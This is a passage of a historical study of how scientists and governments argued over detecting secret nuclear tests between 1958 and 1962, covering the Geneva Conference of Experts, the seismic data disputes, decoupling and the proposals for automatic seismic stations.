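Scientists from both blocs met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958, three years before Pauling wrote that letter, to work out how to detect secret tests. Unlike the Pugwash meetings, this Conference of Experts was official, and Jacobson and Stein describe it as the first time governments had given a group of scientists a specific negotiating task of their own. The day after it ended, Eisenhower offered to negotiate a test ban and to stop testing for a year.

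### The Bethe panel

In January 1958 Dulles complained to the National Security Council that nuclear testing was reducing support for the United States abroad. Killian, now Eisenhower's science adviser, offered to study what a ban would involve. Bethe chaired the panel for the study, and all its members worked on either nuclear weapons or detecting tests.

Their findings are partly declassified in the State Department's *Report of the National Security Council Ad Hoc Working Group*. The panel thought a practical system could identify every test in the Soviet Union and China except some small ones underground. The system would need about 70 stations in the two countries, mobile teams with immediate access to suspicious places, and occasional flights overhead. Later accounts give smaller numbers. Richards and Zavales mention 24 stations in the Soviet Union, but the panel's text gives about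 45 seismic stations there.

The panel also estimated how many tremors would remain in doubt. About 2,500 a year in the Soviet Union and China exceeded a small threshold, whose value is censored. Seismologists could identify 88 per cent of these as earthquakes, leaving 300 that might be bombs. Above a larger threshold, also censored, only about 35 a year would remain in doubt. A government willing to overlook the smallest tests could therefore manage with roughly a ninth as many inspections.

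Bethe and his colleagues admitted they knew little. They warned that a bomb buried in different rock might produce a much weaker tremor than RAINIER, the American underground test of September 1957, and they wanted more underground tests to find out. They could not agree on whether a ban would help or harm the United States militarily, although Jacobson and Stein, who had no access to the panel's report, believed its members more or less unanimously favoured a ban.

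The President's Science Advisory Committee gave clearer advice. It met in Puerto Rico that April and recommended finishing the year's planned tests and then stopping. Killian told Dulles and other officials that the committee questioned the need for five more years of testing to make marginal improvements. Half of the panel report that Bethe presented to the National Security Council dealt with detection, but the Council spent about five of its forty-five minutes on that subject. Jacobson and Stein doubt that the politicians understood how easily new experiments could overturn the estimates.

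### Two readings of the invitation

The Soviet Union announced on 31 March that it was stopping its tests, just as the United States was about to begin a large series. Eisenhower (1958) replied on 8 April in *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*, asking why the two countries should not "at once put our technicians to work" on methods of control. Dulles apparently drafted the letter himself and thought Khrushchev was very unlikely to accept. Khrushchev refused at first, arguing that experts could contribute nothing until governments had agreed to stop testing.

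Eisenhower tried again in a letter on 28 April, calling technical studies "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". The State Department had drafted it without consulting the Defense Department or the Atomic Energy Commission. Khrushchev accepted on 9 May, surprising most American officials, who had not decided what to do if he did.

According to Richards and Zavales, the Soviet side took Eisenhower's sentence to mean that a ban was coming and the experts would settle the details. The Americans meant that the experts would find out whether anyone could police a ban. Eisenhower tried to make this clear in another letter on 10 June, writing that the talks would be "without commitment as to the final decision" on how a halt to testing would relate to other disarmament measures.

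The misunderstanding nearly stopped the conference. TIME's *Conferences* reported that the Russians threatened to boycott it just before it was due to start. They came but spent the first two days trying to make the Western side agree that a successful conference would mean an end to testing. The Western delegates refused. The Soviets then asked for a day's delay, obviously to get instructions, and gave way, according to *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account Scoville wrote for the CIA after serving on Bethe's panel and advising the Western delegation.

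### The delegations

James Fisk, a physicist and vice-president of Bell Telephone Laboratories, led the Western side. The other two American members were Robert Bacher, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, and Ernest Lawrence, who directed the laboratory that included Livermore. Strauss had wanted Teller, but met so much resistance that he proposed Lawrence instead. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, describes Fisk as a neutral chairman, Bacher as a moderate supporter of a ban and Lawrence as an opponent. Officials who balanced the delegation this way probably did not expect the answers to depend on physics alone. Lawrence fell ill during the conference and died soon afterwards, but other Livermore scientists in Geneva kept in touch with Teller by telephone and cable.

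The State Department sent three junior advisers. The most important, its officer in charge of disarmament, was 33. The Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin, who had attended the conferences that founded the United Nations. He never spoke in the formal sessions, but the other participants could see that he had a large say in the Soviet position. The delegation's chairman was Evgeny Fedorov, the geophysicist who later put Rotblat's proposal to the Central Committee. Its scientists included the Nobel prize-winning chemist Nikolai Semenov and Leipunskii, whose work on carbon-14 Sakharov had used.

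Dulles had briefed the three Americans on 6 June. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he told them that their task was purely technical and that officials in Washington would decide whether a system was good enough. He thought an imperfect system might be acceptable if it made cheating too risky. This was a sensible division of labour, but the officials never chose the smallest explosion the system should detect.

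One of the delegates' few political instructions concerned China. The United States wanted control posts there in case the Soviet Union tested on Chinese soil, but it did not recognise the communist government. The delegates therefore had to ask for a "worldwide" system without mentioning China.

### RAINIER and the first-motion test

The delegates agreed fairly easily on how to detect explosions in the air and the sea. Underground tests were much harder, because the only evidence from a contained nuclear explosion came from the RAINIER test. The US Atomic Energy Commission had already embarrassed the Americans by announcing that seismic stations detected the test no more than 250 miles away. Scientists who knew this was wrong protested, and the Commission raised the figure to about 2,300 miles, because a station in Alaska had recorded the test.

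The range mattered because the area a station can watch grows with the square of the distance. Most of the stations that recorded RAINIER were within about 650 miles, and a station with that range covers nearly seven times the area of one that reaches 250 miles. Supporters of a ban could therefore suspect the Commission of trying to make monitoring look hopeless. But the Alaskan record was not much better evidence. The Commission had announced the test in advance, so the seismologists knew when to look. The same instrument recorded many other signals of about the same size over 24 hours, and an analyst without advance notice might well have missed the one from RAINIER.

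The experts relied on the direction of the ground's first motion to identify an explosion. This should be upwards at every station for an explosion but downwards at some for an earthquake. If an earthquake first moves the ground downwards in half of all directions, five stations scattered at random around it would all record an upward movement only once in 32 times. The Western scientists insisted on clear readings from at least five stations, and the Soviet scientists eventually agreed.

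This test can identify some earthquakes, but it cannot prove that an event was an explosion. One clear downward movement shows that the event was an earthquake. If every station records an upward movement, the event might still be an earthquake whose downward movements reached only places without stations. Scoville pointed out that a government could always claim that even a large underground explosion had been an earthquake. Proving otherwise would require radioactive material from the site, and after RAINIER, investigators who knew exactly where to look had needed more than two months to find any.

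### Three designs for a monitoring system

Fedorov proposed 100 to 110 control posts. He based their spacing on how far the sound of an explosion in the air would carry, and relied on existing earthquake stations to help detect underground tests. The Western scientists would not rely on stations run solely by a country that might cheat.

Harold Brown of Livermore and Richard Latter of RAND, both young physicists, produced the American answer. They set out to identify 90 per cent of one-kiloton underground explosions and required first-motion readings from five stations, which would take about 650 posts. The Americans called this a study, not a proposal, and Fedorov made clear that the Soviet Union would never accept such a system.

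On 5 August William Penney, the physicist who led British weapons research, presented a compromise. He kept the American method but raised the threshold to five kilotons. He wanted 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismometers, and about ten ships to cover the oceans. The land posts would be about 1,000 kilometres apart where earthquakes were common and up to 1,700 kilometres apart in quieter areas. Scoville recalls that the Soviets calculated that a five-kiloton system would need only 130 posts.

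| Design | Posts on land | Underground events it could identify |
|---|---|---|
| Fedorov's proposal | 100–110 | By a Western estimate, 5 per cent at 1 kiloton, 50 per cent at 5 and 90 per cent at 20 |
| Brown and Latter's study | about 650 | 90 per cent at 1 kiloton |
| Penney's compromise | 160–170 | 90 per cent at 5 kilotons, but few at 1 |

Raising the threshold from one kiloton to five thus cut the number of posts by about three-quarters, but inspections were still needed. The experts estimated that Penney's system would leave 20 to 100 earthquakes a year that looked like explosions of about five kilotons or more. More posts would reduce that number, so a country that disliked inspectors could accept more posts instead. But the Soviet Union disliked both, and having fewer of both would make a test easier to hide.

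Dulles and the scientists around Eisenhower thought the system only had to deter cheating. Scoville proposed inspecting some of the smaller events at random, so that even a test below five kilotons would carry a risk of exposure. Developing a new weapon would probably take several tests, and each would add to that risk. If each test had a one-in-four chance of exposure, a government that carried out five would have about a three-in-four chance of being caught. Before accepting Penney's design, Fisk tried desperately to find out from Washington whether the remaining risk of undetected tests was acceptable, but failed.

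He also suggested a report listing the strengths and weaknesses of all three systems, which would have left the choice to governments. Fedorov insisted on recommending a single system. After unrecorded informal meetings, the two sides agreed on Penney's system on 11 August. For the next three years, diplomats used its total of about 170 to 180 posts as their starting point.

### Why the Soviet delegates gave way

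Scoville counted three major Soviet concessions. The first was on aircraft, which can collect fresh radioactive debris much sooner than ground stations can. The Soviet scientists argued for weeks that ground stations were enough, evidently because their government feared spying from the air. They then agreed that a country's own aircraft could fly over its territory on routes fixed in advance, with foreign observers on board. The other two concessions came later, when they accepted Penney's number of posts, including 15 to 20 in the Soviet Union, and the principle of inspecting suspicious sites.

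Fisk had noticed the change by late July. In *Telegram Denuc 103 From Geneva*, he listed nine signs that the Russians wanted an agreement soon and would make concessions to get it, and concluded that there had been "important revisions in Fedorov's instructions". Penney had told the British Foreign Office much the same.

The Western scientists probably persuaded the Soviet delegation in one case. The delegation had calculated from theory how far away instruments could detect sound waves. Three Western scientists worked overnight on data from more than 200 observations of real tests and showed that the ranges were much shorter. After some discussion, the Soviet side accepted the Western text with only minor changes. Semenov, however, once remarked that the experimental evidence must be faulty because it contradicted his theories.

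Soviet delegates could not concede the point about aircraft without their government's permission, and the government may have given it because it already wanted a ban. Fisk thought it was worried about a fourth country getting the bomb, a political motive unrelated to debris. Soviet leaders learned from the talks exactly what the West would require, and good technical arguments made it awkward to refuse. The experts therefore had some influence, but it depended on leaders who were willing to accept those requirements.

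Many of the Americans had arrived believing that the Soviet Union planned to keep testing secretly while the West stopped. According to Scoville, everyone he discussed it with on the Western side changed their minds. He argued that a government planning to cheat would have welcomed a less sensitive system, whereas the Soviet delegates pressed for one that could detect a one-kiloton explosion. His argument is weaker than it sounds, because the network they first proposed for that purpose would have identified very few one-kiloton explosions underground. Their later acceptance of Penney's system is better evidence of good faith.

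The Western scientists also changed their position. The agreed conclusions on seismic detection were considerably more optimistic than the Americans had been at the start, though still consistent with the RAINIER data. Neither side told the other everything it knew. Fedorov once announced that Soviet instruments had detected thirty-two American explosions in the Pacific that summer, and gave the time of each. The Americans had attempted thirty-two, but two had failed, so the Soviets must have got the times some other way, perhaps by listening to American radio traffic.

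### What the experts left open

The delegates declared in their final communiqué that it was technically feasible to set up "a workable and effective control system", with "certain capabilities and limitations". They had agreed on the equipment, the number of posts on each continent, and a staff of about thirty specialists at each post. They made no recommendation on detecting tests at very high altitudes, with which neither side admitted any experience.

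The experts did not settle who would work at the posts. Fedorov thought one or two foreigners at each would be enough, and the Western scientists declined to discuss this because they considered it a political question. With twenty posts in the Soviet Union, his plan meant at most forty foreigners, while an entirely foreign staff would have meant about six hundred. So until the two governments agreed on staffing, the Soviet concession on the number of posts meant much less than it seemed to.

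The gap on inspection was worse. The experts wrote that when the control organisation could not identify a suspicious event, it "can send an inspection group to the site". The Western side wanted an inspection after every such event. The Soviet side wanted the organisation to decide case by case and each member to have a veto, so that a country could block an inspection of its own test site. Both sides could accept the wording because "can" allowed inspections without requiring them. Lack of time was partly to blame, since the experts reached the subject last and the Western scientists never followed up their first outline with detailed proposals.

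### From the report to the moratorium

On 22 August Eisenhower offered to open negotiations on 31 October and to stop testing for a year from that date, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. He said he would extend the halt year by year if an inspection system was working and other disarmament talks were making progress. Khrushchev objected to the time limit and the conditions but accepted the date. Britain made a similar offer.

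The announcement was slightly less sudden than it looks, because Fisk and Penney had told their leaders several days earlier what to expect. The State Department and the science advisers wanted to negotiate. The Atomic Energy Commission and the Defense Department still thought a separate test ban would endanger the country, but they accepted negotiations in return for the one-year limit and the link to other disarmament.

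Even without the experts' report, some kind of pause in testing was likely by late August. Dulles had argued for an American halt in March and lost, so he did not need a conference to convince him. In March even Bethe had wanted the planned test series to go ahead, but most of it was now over. Strauss had also left the Commission, and the Soviet announcement had put the United States on the defensive. The report did more to bring about formal negotiations. American diplomats had said for years that the lack of agreed controls was the main obstacle to disarmament, so they could hardly refuse to talk once their own scientists had agreed on controls with the Soviet side. Burr and Montford likewise think the report was positive enough to make the decision easier.

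Teller and other critics thought the Soviet Union had manoeuvred the United States into a ban. He accused the experts of understating the system's limits and ignoring deliberate evasion, in which, he wrote, "the bootlegger has a great advantage" over the police. He had said the same of Bethe's panel. But both groups did discuss evasion. *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* lists an appendix to the panel's report in which Brown and Bethe discussed how underground tests could be concealed. The American agenda for Geneva included the question of whether a 50-kiloton explosion could pass for one of ten kilotons or even one kiloton. At the conference itself, Brown, Latter and a Defense Department scientist described various methods of evasion.

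Teller was more accurate about the result. The Soviet delegates belittled these presentations, and the final report mentioned evasion only in passing. Bethe even presented a paper arguing that decoupling could not muffle an underground explosion, a conclusion he had to abandon the following year.

The reliance on the RAINIER test did more damage. The experts had made a ban negotiable partly by sounding surer than their evidence allowed. Everyone involved knew that a single 1.7-kiloton explosion was a poor basis for a worldwide monitoring system, and Bethe's panel had secretly warned its own government that other tests might produce weaker signals. A scientist can correct a published estimate without much fuss, but the two governments were about to treat these estimates as agreed terms, so whichever asked for a correction would look as if it were backing out.

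All three powers hurried to test before the deadline. On 28 October John McCone, the new chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, reported Dulles's public warning that the United States would plan to resume testing if the Soviets tested after the 31st, according to notes on the commission's minutes published by the advocacy group ICAAD. The diplomats met in Geneva on the 31st and spent three weeks arguing about the agenda. By then the Americans had set off several more underground explosions in Nevada, and their seismologists had begun to compare the records with the experts' figures.

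## Why the experts' agreement broke down in 1959

The American test series in Nevada, Hardtack II, ended on 30 October 1958, the day before the diplomats first met. By Jacobson and Stein's count it included eight underground nuclear explosions, but only two, Logan (5 kilotons) and Blanca (19 kilotons), gave signals strong enough to be of much use for studying monitoring. Until then seismologists had only RAINIER to work from, and the two new explosions showed that they had misread it.

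### A weaker signal than expected

Seismologists had estimated RAINIER's magnitude by averaging readings from seven nearby stations, leaving out three others within the same distance that had picked up nothing. For Logan and Blanca, the same seven stations gave magnitudes of 4.6 and 5.0, while a fuller set of seventeen gave 4.4 and 4.8. The seven evidently read about 0.2 too high, so the Americans lowered RAINIER's magnitude by about that much. Because the magnitude scale is logarithmic, a drop of 0.2 means a signal about 63 per cent as strong. This fits the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, which records that Eisenhower's advisers heard on 30 December that the new signals were about 60 per cent of those expected.

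More earthquakes would therefore resemble a bomb of any given size, and the first-motion test was also less reliable than the experts had assumed. The Americans concluded that the Geneva system could do at about 20 kilotons what the experts had promised at 5. Estimates of how many events a year it would fail to identify rose quickly:

| Estimate | Unidentified events a year equivalent to 5 kilotons or more |
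|---|---|
| Conference of Experts, August 1958 | 20–100 |
| President's Science Advisory Committee, 5 January 1959 | at least ten times as many |
| Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, to a Senate subcommittee, 28 January 1959 | 700–3,000 |
| Berkner panel, March 1959 | 1,500, or 300 with better equipment |

According to Romney, at least 100 of these events were in the Soviet Union and China. In December the Western delegations had proposed inspecting every unidentified event of 5 kilotons or more. By the panel's figures, that proposal would now require about 1,500 inspections a year worldwide, but the Soviet Union had found it hard to accept any.

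The scientists who first analysed the data thought the change was within experimental error, and some members of the President's committee later felt they had approved the conclusions too hastily. Eisenhower was reportedly furious at the news but insisted on sharing it with the Soviet government. When the American negotiator James Wadsworth did so on 5 January, his Soviet counterpart Tsarapkin refused to reopen the 1958 report. Wadsworth later wrote that the data "spread a pall over the negotiations".

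The Atomic Energy Commission had already written to the State Department on 23 December, proposing to ban only atmospheric tests for the time being. Its chairman, McCone, followed up early in 1959 in *Letter From McCone to John Foster Dulles*, reporting that American scientists seemed to agree completely that the Geneva system was inadequate. They mostly agreed that it needed changes, but Bethe said publicly that an effective system was still possible.

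### Latter's big hole

Meanwhile Teller had asked scientists at Livermore and RAND how a violator might evade the Geneva system. They considered exploding a bomb in a porous container or in one that expanded. Albert Latter of RAND returned to decoupling, an idea Bethe had dismissed at Geneva, in which a bomb is exploded in an underground cavity to muffle its seismic signal.

A bomb packed tightly into rock crushes and permanently deforms the rock around it. In a big enough cavity, the pressure on the walls stays low enough for the rock to give slightly and spring back, so much less of the energy goes into seismic waves. Latter calculated that this effect, called decoupling, could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300. A 300-kiloton explosion, twenty times the size of Hiroshima's, would then produce the same seismic signal as a one-kiloton explosion.

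Killian had appointed a panel under Lloyd Berkner, who ran the research organisation Associated Universities, to find ways to restore the Geneva system's performance. The panel also considered Latter's theory. *Memorandum From Berkner to Killian* enclosed the panel's secret calculations from March 1959. If the rock could withstand a pressure of 50 atmospheres, a one-kiloton explosion needed a spherical cavity 33 metres in radius, and the volume had to grow in proportion to the yield. Washing out a cavity for a 7-kiloton explosion in a salt dome would take six months to a year and cost 4 to 7 million dollars.

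The panel's theory put the reduction at a factor of 700, higher than Latter's figure. At that factor, a system that could just detect 5 kilotons would miss an explosion of 3.5 megatons. But on the panel's assumptions, hiding one that large would require a hole about a kilometre across, costing about 3.5 billion dollars. The panel also admitted that it did not know how often rock had cracks, which could spoil the effect. Its theory also predicted a ground shock about thirty times weaker than those that explosions in the open air actually produced, which the panel called a paradox.

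In its summary, the panel nevertheless said only that decoupling could reduce the signal "by a factor of ten or more". Richards and Zavales read this as a less pessimistic estimate than Latter's, while Jacobson and Stein call it such a great understatement that it was grossly misleading. The secret report suggests a reason for the lower figure. Two Hardtack II explosions of roughly equal yield had given signals that differed tenfold, although nobody had tried to muffle either. A measurement therefore supported the factor of ten, but not the factor of 700. Latter, Bethe and Romney all signed the report, so the panel was probably not trying to hide the larger number from the government. But a politician who saw only the summary could easily have taken ten as the best estimate.

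The public could not judge the argument, because the government did not release Latter's theory until 22 December 1959. For most of the year, people who were mainly worried about decoupling had to argue in public about the Hardtack II data instead.

### What the Berkner panel proposed

The panel was fairly hopeful about monitoring. In January, the State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement* shows, it put forward four ways to improve the Geneva system without adding staffed posts:

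- studying surface waves, which travel along the outside of the Earth and might alone identify at least a quarter of earthquakes equivalent to 5 kilotons or more;
- placing unstaffed stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake regions;
- giving each control post 100 seismometers instead of 10, to separate signals better from background noise;
- putting seismometers in holes several thousand feet deep, where they might detect signals a tenth as strong.

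The most promising option was to add unstaffed stations. According to Richards and Zavales, the panel thought these could identify 98 per cent of one-kiloton events. But each staffed post would need about 35 unstaffed stations, and someone would have to visit each station every month or two. A government that disliked having twenty foreign-designed posts on its territory was unlikely to welcome hundreds of additional stations.

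The panel also wanted a large research programme, including experiments on concealment, that would cost more than 52 million dollars over two years. It advised that the work should have a single budget and central direction (State Department, *Memorandum for Killian*, 1959). Before 1960, pure seismology in the United States received only about 0.7 million dollars a year.

### Technical Working Group II

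The Soviet government refused for months to discuss the new data. It gave way in November 1959, and American, British and Soviet seismologists and physicists met in Geneva as Technical Working Group II. Fisk and Fedorov again led the American and Soviet delegations. Barth, who studied the verbatim transcripts, found that the two delegations first disagreed about the purpose of the meeting. The Americans had instructions to reassess the 1958 system, but Fedorov treated the 1958 report as binding and the new data as mere "views".

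Much of the quarrel concerned the Benioff seismograph, the standard American instrument. The Soviet scientists said it distorted signals and did not meet the 1958 specification, so data from it had no bearing on the Geneva system. Fisk replied that no existing instrument met the specification, Soviet ones included. In the second week the delegates discovered that the Russian and English texts of the 1958 report differed, and that each side could read them as recommending the kind of instrument it already used. The only American scientist at the 1958 conference who was fluent in Russian had left before the final drafting.

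The Americans then built a seismograph to the Soviet reading of the specification and set it up in Oklahoma beside one like those used for Hardtack II. A small earthquake occurred within eight hours, and the Soviet version was considerably worse at showing the first motion. The Soviet delegation still maintained that the Hardtack II data were irrelevant, though by then this was hard to defend on scientific grounds.

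The Soviet side had a better case about the seismic shadow zone. A few hundred kilometres down, seismic waves slow and spread out as they pass through a layer of the Earth, so stations roughly 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres from an explosion receive weak signals or none. The seismologist Yurii Riznichenko wanted to exclude readings from this zone until someone worked out how to correct them. He also wanted to exclude two Californian stations with unusually low readings. Romney insisted on using all the data, and the American statistician John Tukey accused Riznichenko of distorting the numbers. For Blanca, the American method gave an average magnitude of 4.8 and the Soviet method 5.1.

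Each side then fitted a line through its own figures to relate magnitude to yield. Barth gives the American relation as *M* = 3.65 + log *Y* and the Soviet one as *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*. For a one-kiloton explosion the logarithm is zero, so the Americans expected a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviets 4.2. The experts of 1958 had assumed that about 10,000 earthquakes a year were bigger than a one-kiloton explosion. The Americans now said 25,000, while the Soviets said 7,400 and then, in their final report, 3,000.

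The discussion of decoupling went no better. Fedorov at first refused to discuss it and asked why Latter, a declared opponent of a ban, had come to Geneva at all. One Soviet scientist argued that a cavity would make almost no difference to the signal, and another that it might even strengthen it. British scientists presented results from small TNT experiments that supported Latter's theory. In Jacobson and Stein's account, the Soviet scientists eventually accepted the theory but said nobody had shown that it would work in practice. Barth instead reports that they rejected it as speculation.

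The two sides also disagreed about which events should qualify for inspection. Fedorov wanted to inspect only those with a positive sign of an explosion. The Americans replied that no such sign existed, and that the Soviet rules would have classed Logan and Blanca as earthquakes.

After twenty-one meetings, the scientists produced a short report on 18 December with four annexes. One listed the equipment improvements they all accepted, and the other three set out the American, British and Soviet views. The British mostly sided with the Americans, except on magnitudes and the number of earthquakes. Eleven days later, Eisenhower blamed "politically guided Soviet experts" and said the United States considered itself free to resume testing but would give notice first.

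### What magnitude 4.75 would have meant

On 11 February 1960 the United States tried to break the deadlock by proposing a treaty that would ban underground tests only above a seismic magnitude of 4.75, which the Americans thought the system could monitor. The Soviet Union accepted this threshold in March, provided that both sides also observed a moratorium on smaller tests.

Neither side knew what size of explosion the threshold allowed. Richards and Zavales believe Romney was then using *m* = 3.9 + ⅔ log *Y*, a different line from the one in the transcripts. They compare it with the later relations for Nevada and Kazakhstan, which seismologists published in 1981 and 1992. To find the yield, subtract the first number from 4.75, divide by the second, and raise ten to the result:

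| Relation | Calculation | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
|---|---|---|
| American, about 1959: *m* = 3.9 + ⅔ log *Y* | 0.85 ÷ ⅔ = 1.28 | about 19 kilotons |
| Nevada, later: *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y* | 0.83 ÷ 0.81 = 1.02 | about 10 kilotons |
| Kazakhstan, later: *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y* | 0.30 ÷ 0.75 = 0.40 | about 2.5 kilotons |

The treaty would therefore have let the United States test at about half the yield it expected, and the Soviet Union at only about a quarter of the American limit, even though the two limits were nominally equal. Either country might have accused the other of bad faith when it discovered the difference.

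The same difference would have made Soviet tests easier to catch. The 1959 relation gives a 5-kiloton explosion a magnitude of about 4.4, but in Kazakhstan the magnitude would have been about 5.0. That signal is four times as strong, and far fewer earthquakes produce one that large.

A hint that the relation between yield and signal strength varied from place to place came in March 1960, when Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia. They reported that it had shaken the ground as much as a 5-kiloton nuclear explosion would have under RAINIER's conditions. Latter said he did not believe the report because it gave no details to confirm it. Modern relations between yield and signal strength suggest it was right. The Americans did not see the variation clearly until December 1961, when GNOME, a 3-kiloton explosion in salt in New Mexico, gave stronger signals than the 5-kiloton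 Logan explosion had in Nevada.

### Were the scientists serving their governments?

Richards and Zavales judge Romney's 1959 testimony very inaccurate. He told the senators that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s the number was approximately zero. He had overestimated the number of earthquakes and underestimated how small an event a good network could detect, and his magnitudes were wrong for Soviet rock. By the late 1960s seismologists met the American standard of 1963 without the Geneva network, which would probably have done about ten times better than the standard required.

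But the Soviet scientists were wrong to defend the first-motion test, which turned out to be very unreliable, as the Americans had begun to suspect. Seismologists instead learned to compare surface waves with body waves, which travel through the Earth's interior. Earthquakes produce surface waves about six times stronger, on average, than explosions of the same body-wave magnitude. The Berkner panel had put surface waves on its list in January 1959, but the method was not ready in time to help the negotiators.

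The true magnitudes lay almost exactly midway between the two delegations' estimates. The later Nevada relation gives a magnitude of 3.92 for a one-kiloton explosion, compared with the American estimate of 3.65 and the Soviet estimate of 4.2. For Blanca it gives 4.96, between the estimates of 4.8 and 5.1. Modern earthquake counts imply that roughly 9,000 earthquakes a year exceed the magnitude of a one-kiloton Nevada explosion, close to the 10,000 that the experts had assumed in 1958. For an explosion in Kazakhstan, the number is closer to 2,700. This is close to the final Soviet estimate, but only by luck, because the Soviet scientists were using Nevada data.

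Honest scientists with three explosions to study could be expected to make errors of this size. But chance alone would not have divided them by nationality. Barth found that every scientist's position matched his country's, although the Americans disagreed widely among themselves about a test ban. No Soviet scientist defended the Benioff seismograph, and no American criticised it.

The Americans were less united at home. Romney told the Senate subcommittee that the temporary stations set up for Hardtack II had on average given better results than the permanent ones. A few days later Bethe told the subcommittee that the temporary stations were generally not as good, which two Soviet scientists had also argued in *Pravda*. Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist in the American delegation, testified in April 1960 that Americans had probably overemphasised the new earthquake estimates, because the uncertainty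 in the estimates was larger than the change in them.

Jacobson and Stein infer that the Soviet scientists had orders not to accept anything that made the 1958 system look weaker. The Americans had no equivalent orders, but they knew how much their government cared about verification, and Fisk said they had tried to be as careful and conservative as they could. Barth found no evidence in the transcripts that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments. Most likely, the thin data supported a range of answers, and each delegation settled on one that suited its task. The argument over the Benioff seismograph after the Oklahoma experiment is the clearest exception to this explanation.

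The two delegations' failure to agree on which readings to count is more damaging to Haas's theory, because it shows that they did not share standards of validity. They had never formed an epistemic community across the two blocs, even if their signatures in 1958 had made it look that way. The American delegates came closer to being one on seismology, because supporters and opponents of a ban among them agreed that the new data mattered.

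### Project Vela

The disagreement persuaded the American government to pay for better data. Project Vela, which began in 1959 under the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency, carried out much of the Berkner panel's programme. Barth estimates that the department increased government funding for seismology more than thirtyfold in the early 1960s.

Under Vela, the US Coast and Geodetic Survey built the World-Wide Standard Seismograph Network, which soon had about 125 stations, most outside the United States. The stations used the same type of instrument and recorded continuously, so researchers no longer had to argue over readings from mismatched equipment. Six stations picked up the first Soviet underground nuclear test in October 1961. The network's earthquake records later helped geologists develop the theory of plate tectonics.

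Vela's planners had less success with nuclear experiments. The Soviet Union objected that the United States could use them to develop weapons, and the Defense Department did plan to study weapons effects in the same explosions. Because the two sides could not agree on safeguards, the Americans postponed these tests indefinitely. Chemical explosions in salt cavities broadly confirmed Latter's theory, but the seismic signal shrank by a factor of less than 300. Digging the cavities was also harder than the theory implied. In 1962 the Americans planned one for an explosion of only 100 tons, at a cost of $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that without starting to build it.

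Some of the new findings made monitoring look harder. Seismologists using standard assumptions about the Earth's crust placed the GNOME explosion about 130 kilometres underground, when it had been at 350 metres, and so would have classed it as an earthquake. An explosion in loose gravelly soil produced a seismic signal about a seventh as strong as one in the volcanic rock of Nevada. But placing seismometers in deep boreholes made them five to ten times more sensitive, much as the Berkner panel had hoped.

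Vela's researchers also found that earlier estimates of the number of Soviet earthquakes had been extrapolated from the records of two years, 1932 and 1936. With newer data, they lowered the estimate for shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.0 from 600 a year to about 170, and for those above 4.75 from 100 to about 40. By the summer of 1962, American officials therefore had far fewer suspicious events to worry about, and a weaker technical case for the number of inspections they had been demanding.

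## Did the 1962 proposal for automatic seismic stations move governments?

While Vela's researchers were reducing the number of earthquakes that could be mistaken for nuclear tests, the Soviet government had stopped accepting inspections. It had offered three a year in July 1960, but its draft treaty of 28 November 1961 did not mention them. The United States still wanted twelve to twenty. In September 1962, an unofficial conference in London proposed getting around the dispute with sealed, unstaffed seismic stations.

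Unstaffed stations were originally an American idea. The Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1962) reported that American negotiators had earlier suggested them as a supplement to control posts and inspectors, and the Berkner panel had wanted hundreds. The London proposal was to use them instead of foreign-staffed posts and most inspections.

### The London statement

Pugwash held two conferences in England that summer. About 50 people discussed disarmament in Cambridge in the last week of August, and about 200 met in London the week after. Six of them signed the London statement. The Americans were David Inglis, Richard Leghorn and Alexander Rich. The Soviets were the physicists Lev Artsimovich and Igor Tamm, and Yurii Riznichenko, the only seismologist among the six, who had disputed the American data in Geneva in 1959.

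A "black box" was a large underground vault that inspectors would seal between visits. An American paper of January 1963 describes the likely contents: seismometers for short and long waves, each recording movement in three directions, plus a clock, calibration equipment and a recorder that could run for two or three months. Couriers would collect the records, and an international authority would analyse them.

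Such a station avoided two of the problems of 1958. It needed no resident foreigners, and the host country's technicians could not easily alter its records. It could also stand close to the earthquakes, where it might record enough detail to show that a small tremor was natural, so fewer tremors would need an inspection. The six scientists wrote that an international commission would "need to request very few on-site inspections". This still allowed for some inspections, so the three Soviet scientists who signed the statement conceded more than their government did at the time.

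### How the idea reached Khrushchev and Kennedy

On 28 September, three weeks after the London conference, Khrushchev (1962) raised the idea of automatic stations in a private letter to Kennedy. He said the Soviet Union did not doubt that national instruments could detect underground tests, but was willing to remove American doubts. He credited the idea to two British scientists, Penney and the geophysicist Edward Bullard.

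Kennedy discussed the letter with his advisers the next day. *Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962*, a transcript in the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition, records that Charles Bohlen, a specialist on the Soviet Union, asked whether Khrushchev had proposed such stations before. His colleague Llewellyn Thompson thought the stations would give some added assurance if they reported continuously by radio, because the Americans would know at once if one stopped working. Kennedy then replied, in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, that the suggestions deserved "intensive development". But he wanted more than the two or three stations Khrushchev had mentioned, and he also wanted a modest number of inspections.

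The two leaders later disagreed about whose idea it was. When Khrushchev again credited British scientists in December, Kennedy replied in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that he had heard of it as a Soviet proposal. He added that the American signatories had spoken only for themselves and that none was a seismologist. Jacobson and Stein report that Western officials considered Khrushchev's version a plain error. But Kennedy's secret reply that autumn had also named Bullard and Penney. A list of participants in Brennan (1963), *Personal Notes on the "Pugwash" Conferences on Science & World Affairs*, places both men in Cambridge with Leghorn and all three Soviet signatories the week before the London conference, so the idea may well have come from both sides. Each leader also had a reason to credit the other side, since Khrushchev could present himself as accepting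 a Western suggestion and Kennedy could treat the statement as a Soviet proposal that did not bind him.

### From the Geneva session to the January talks

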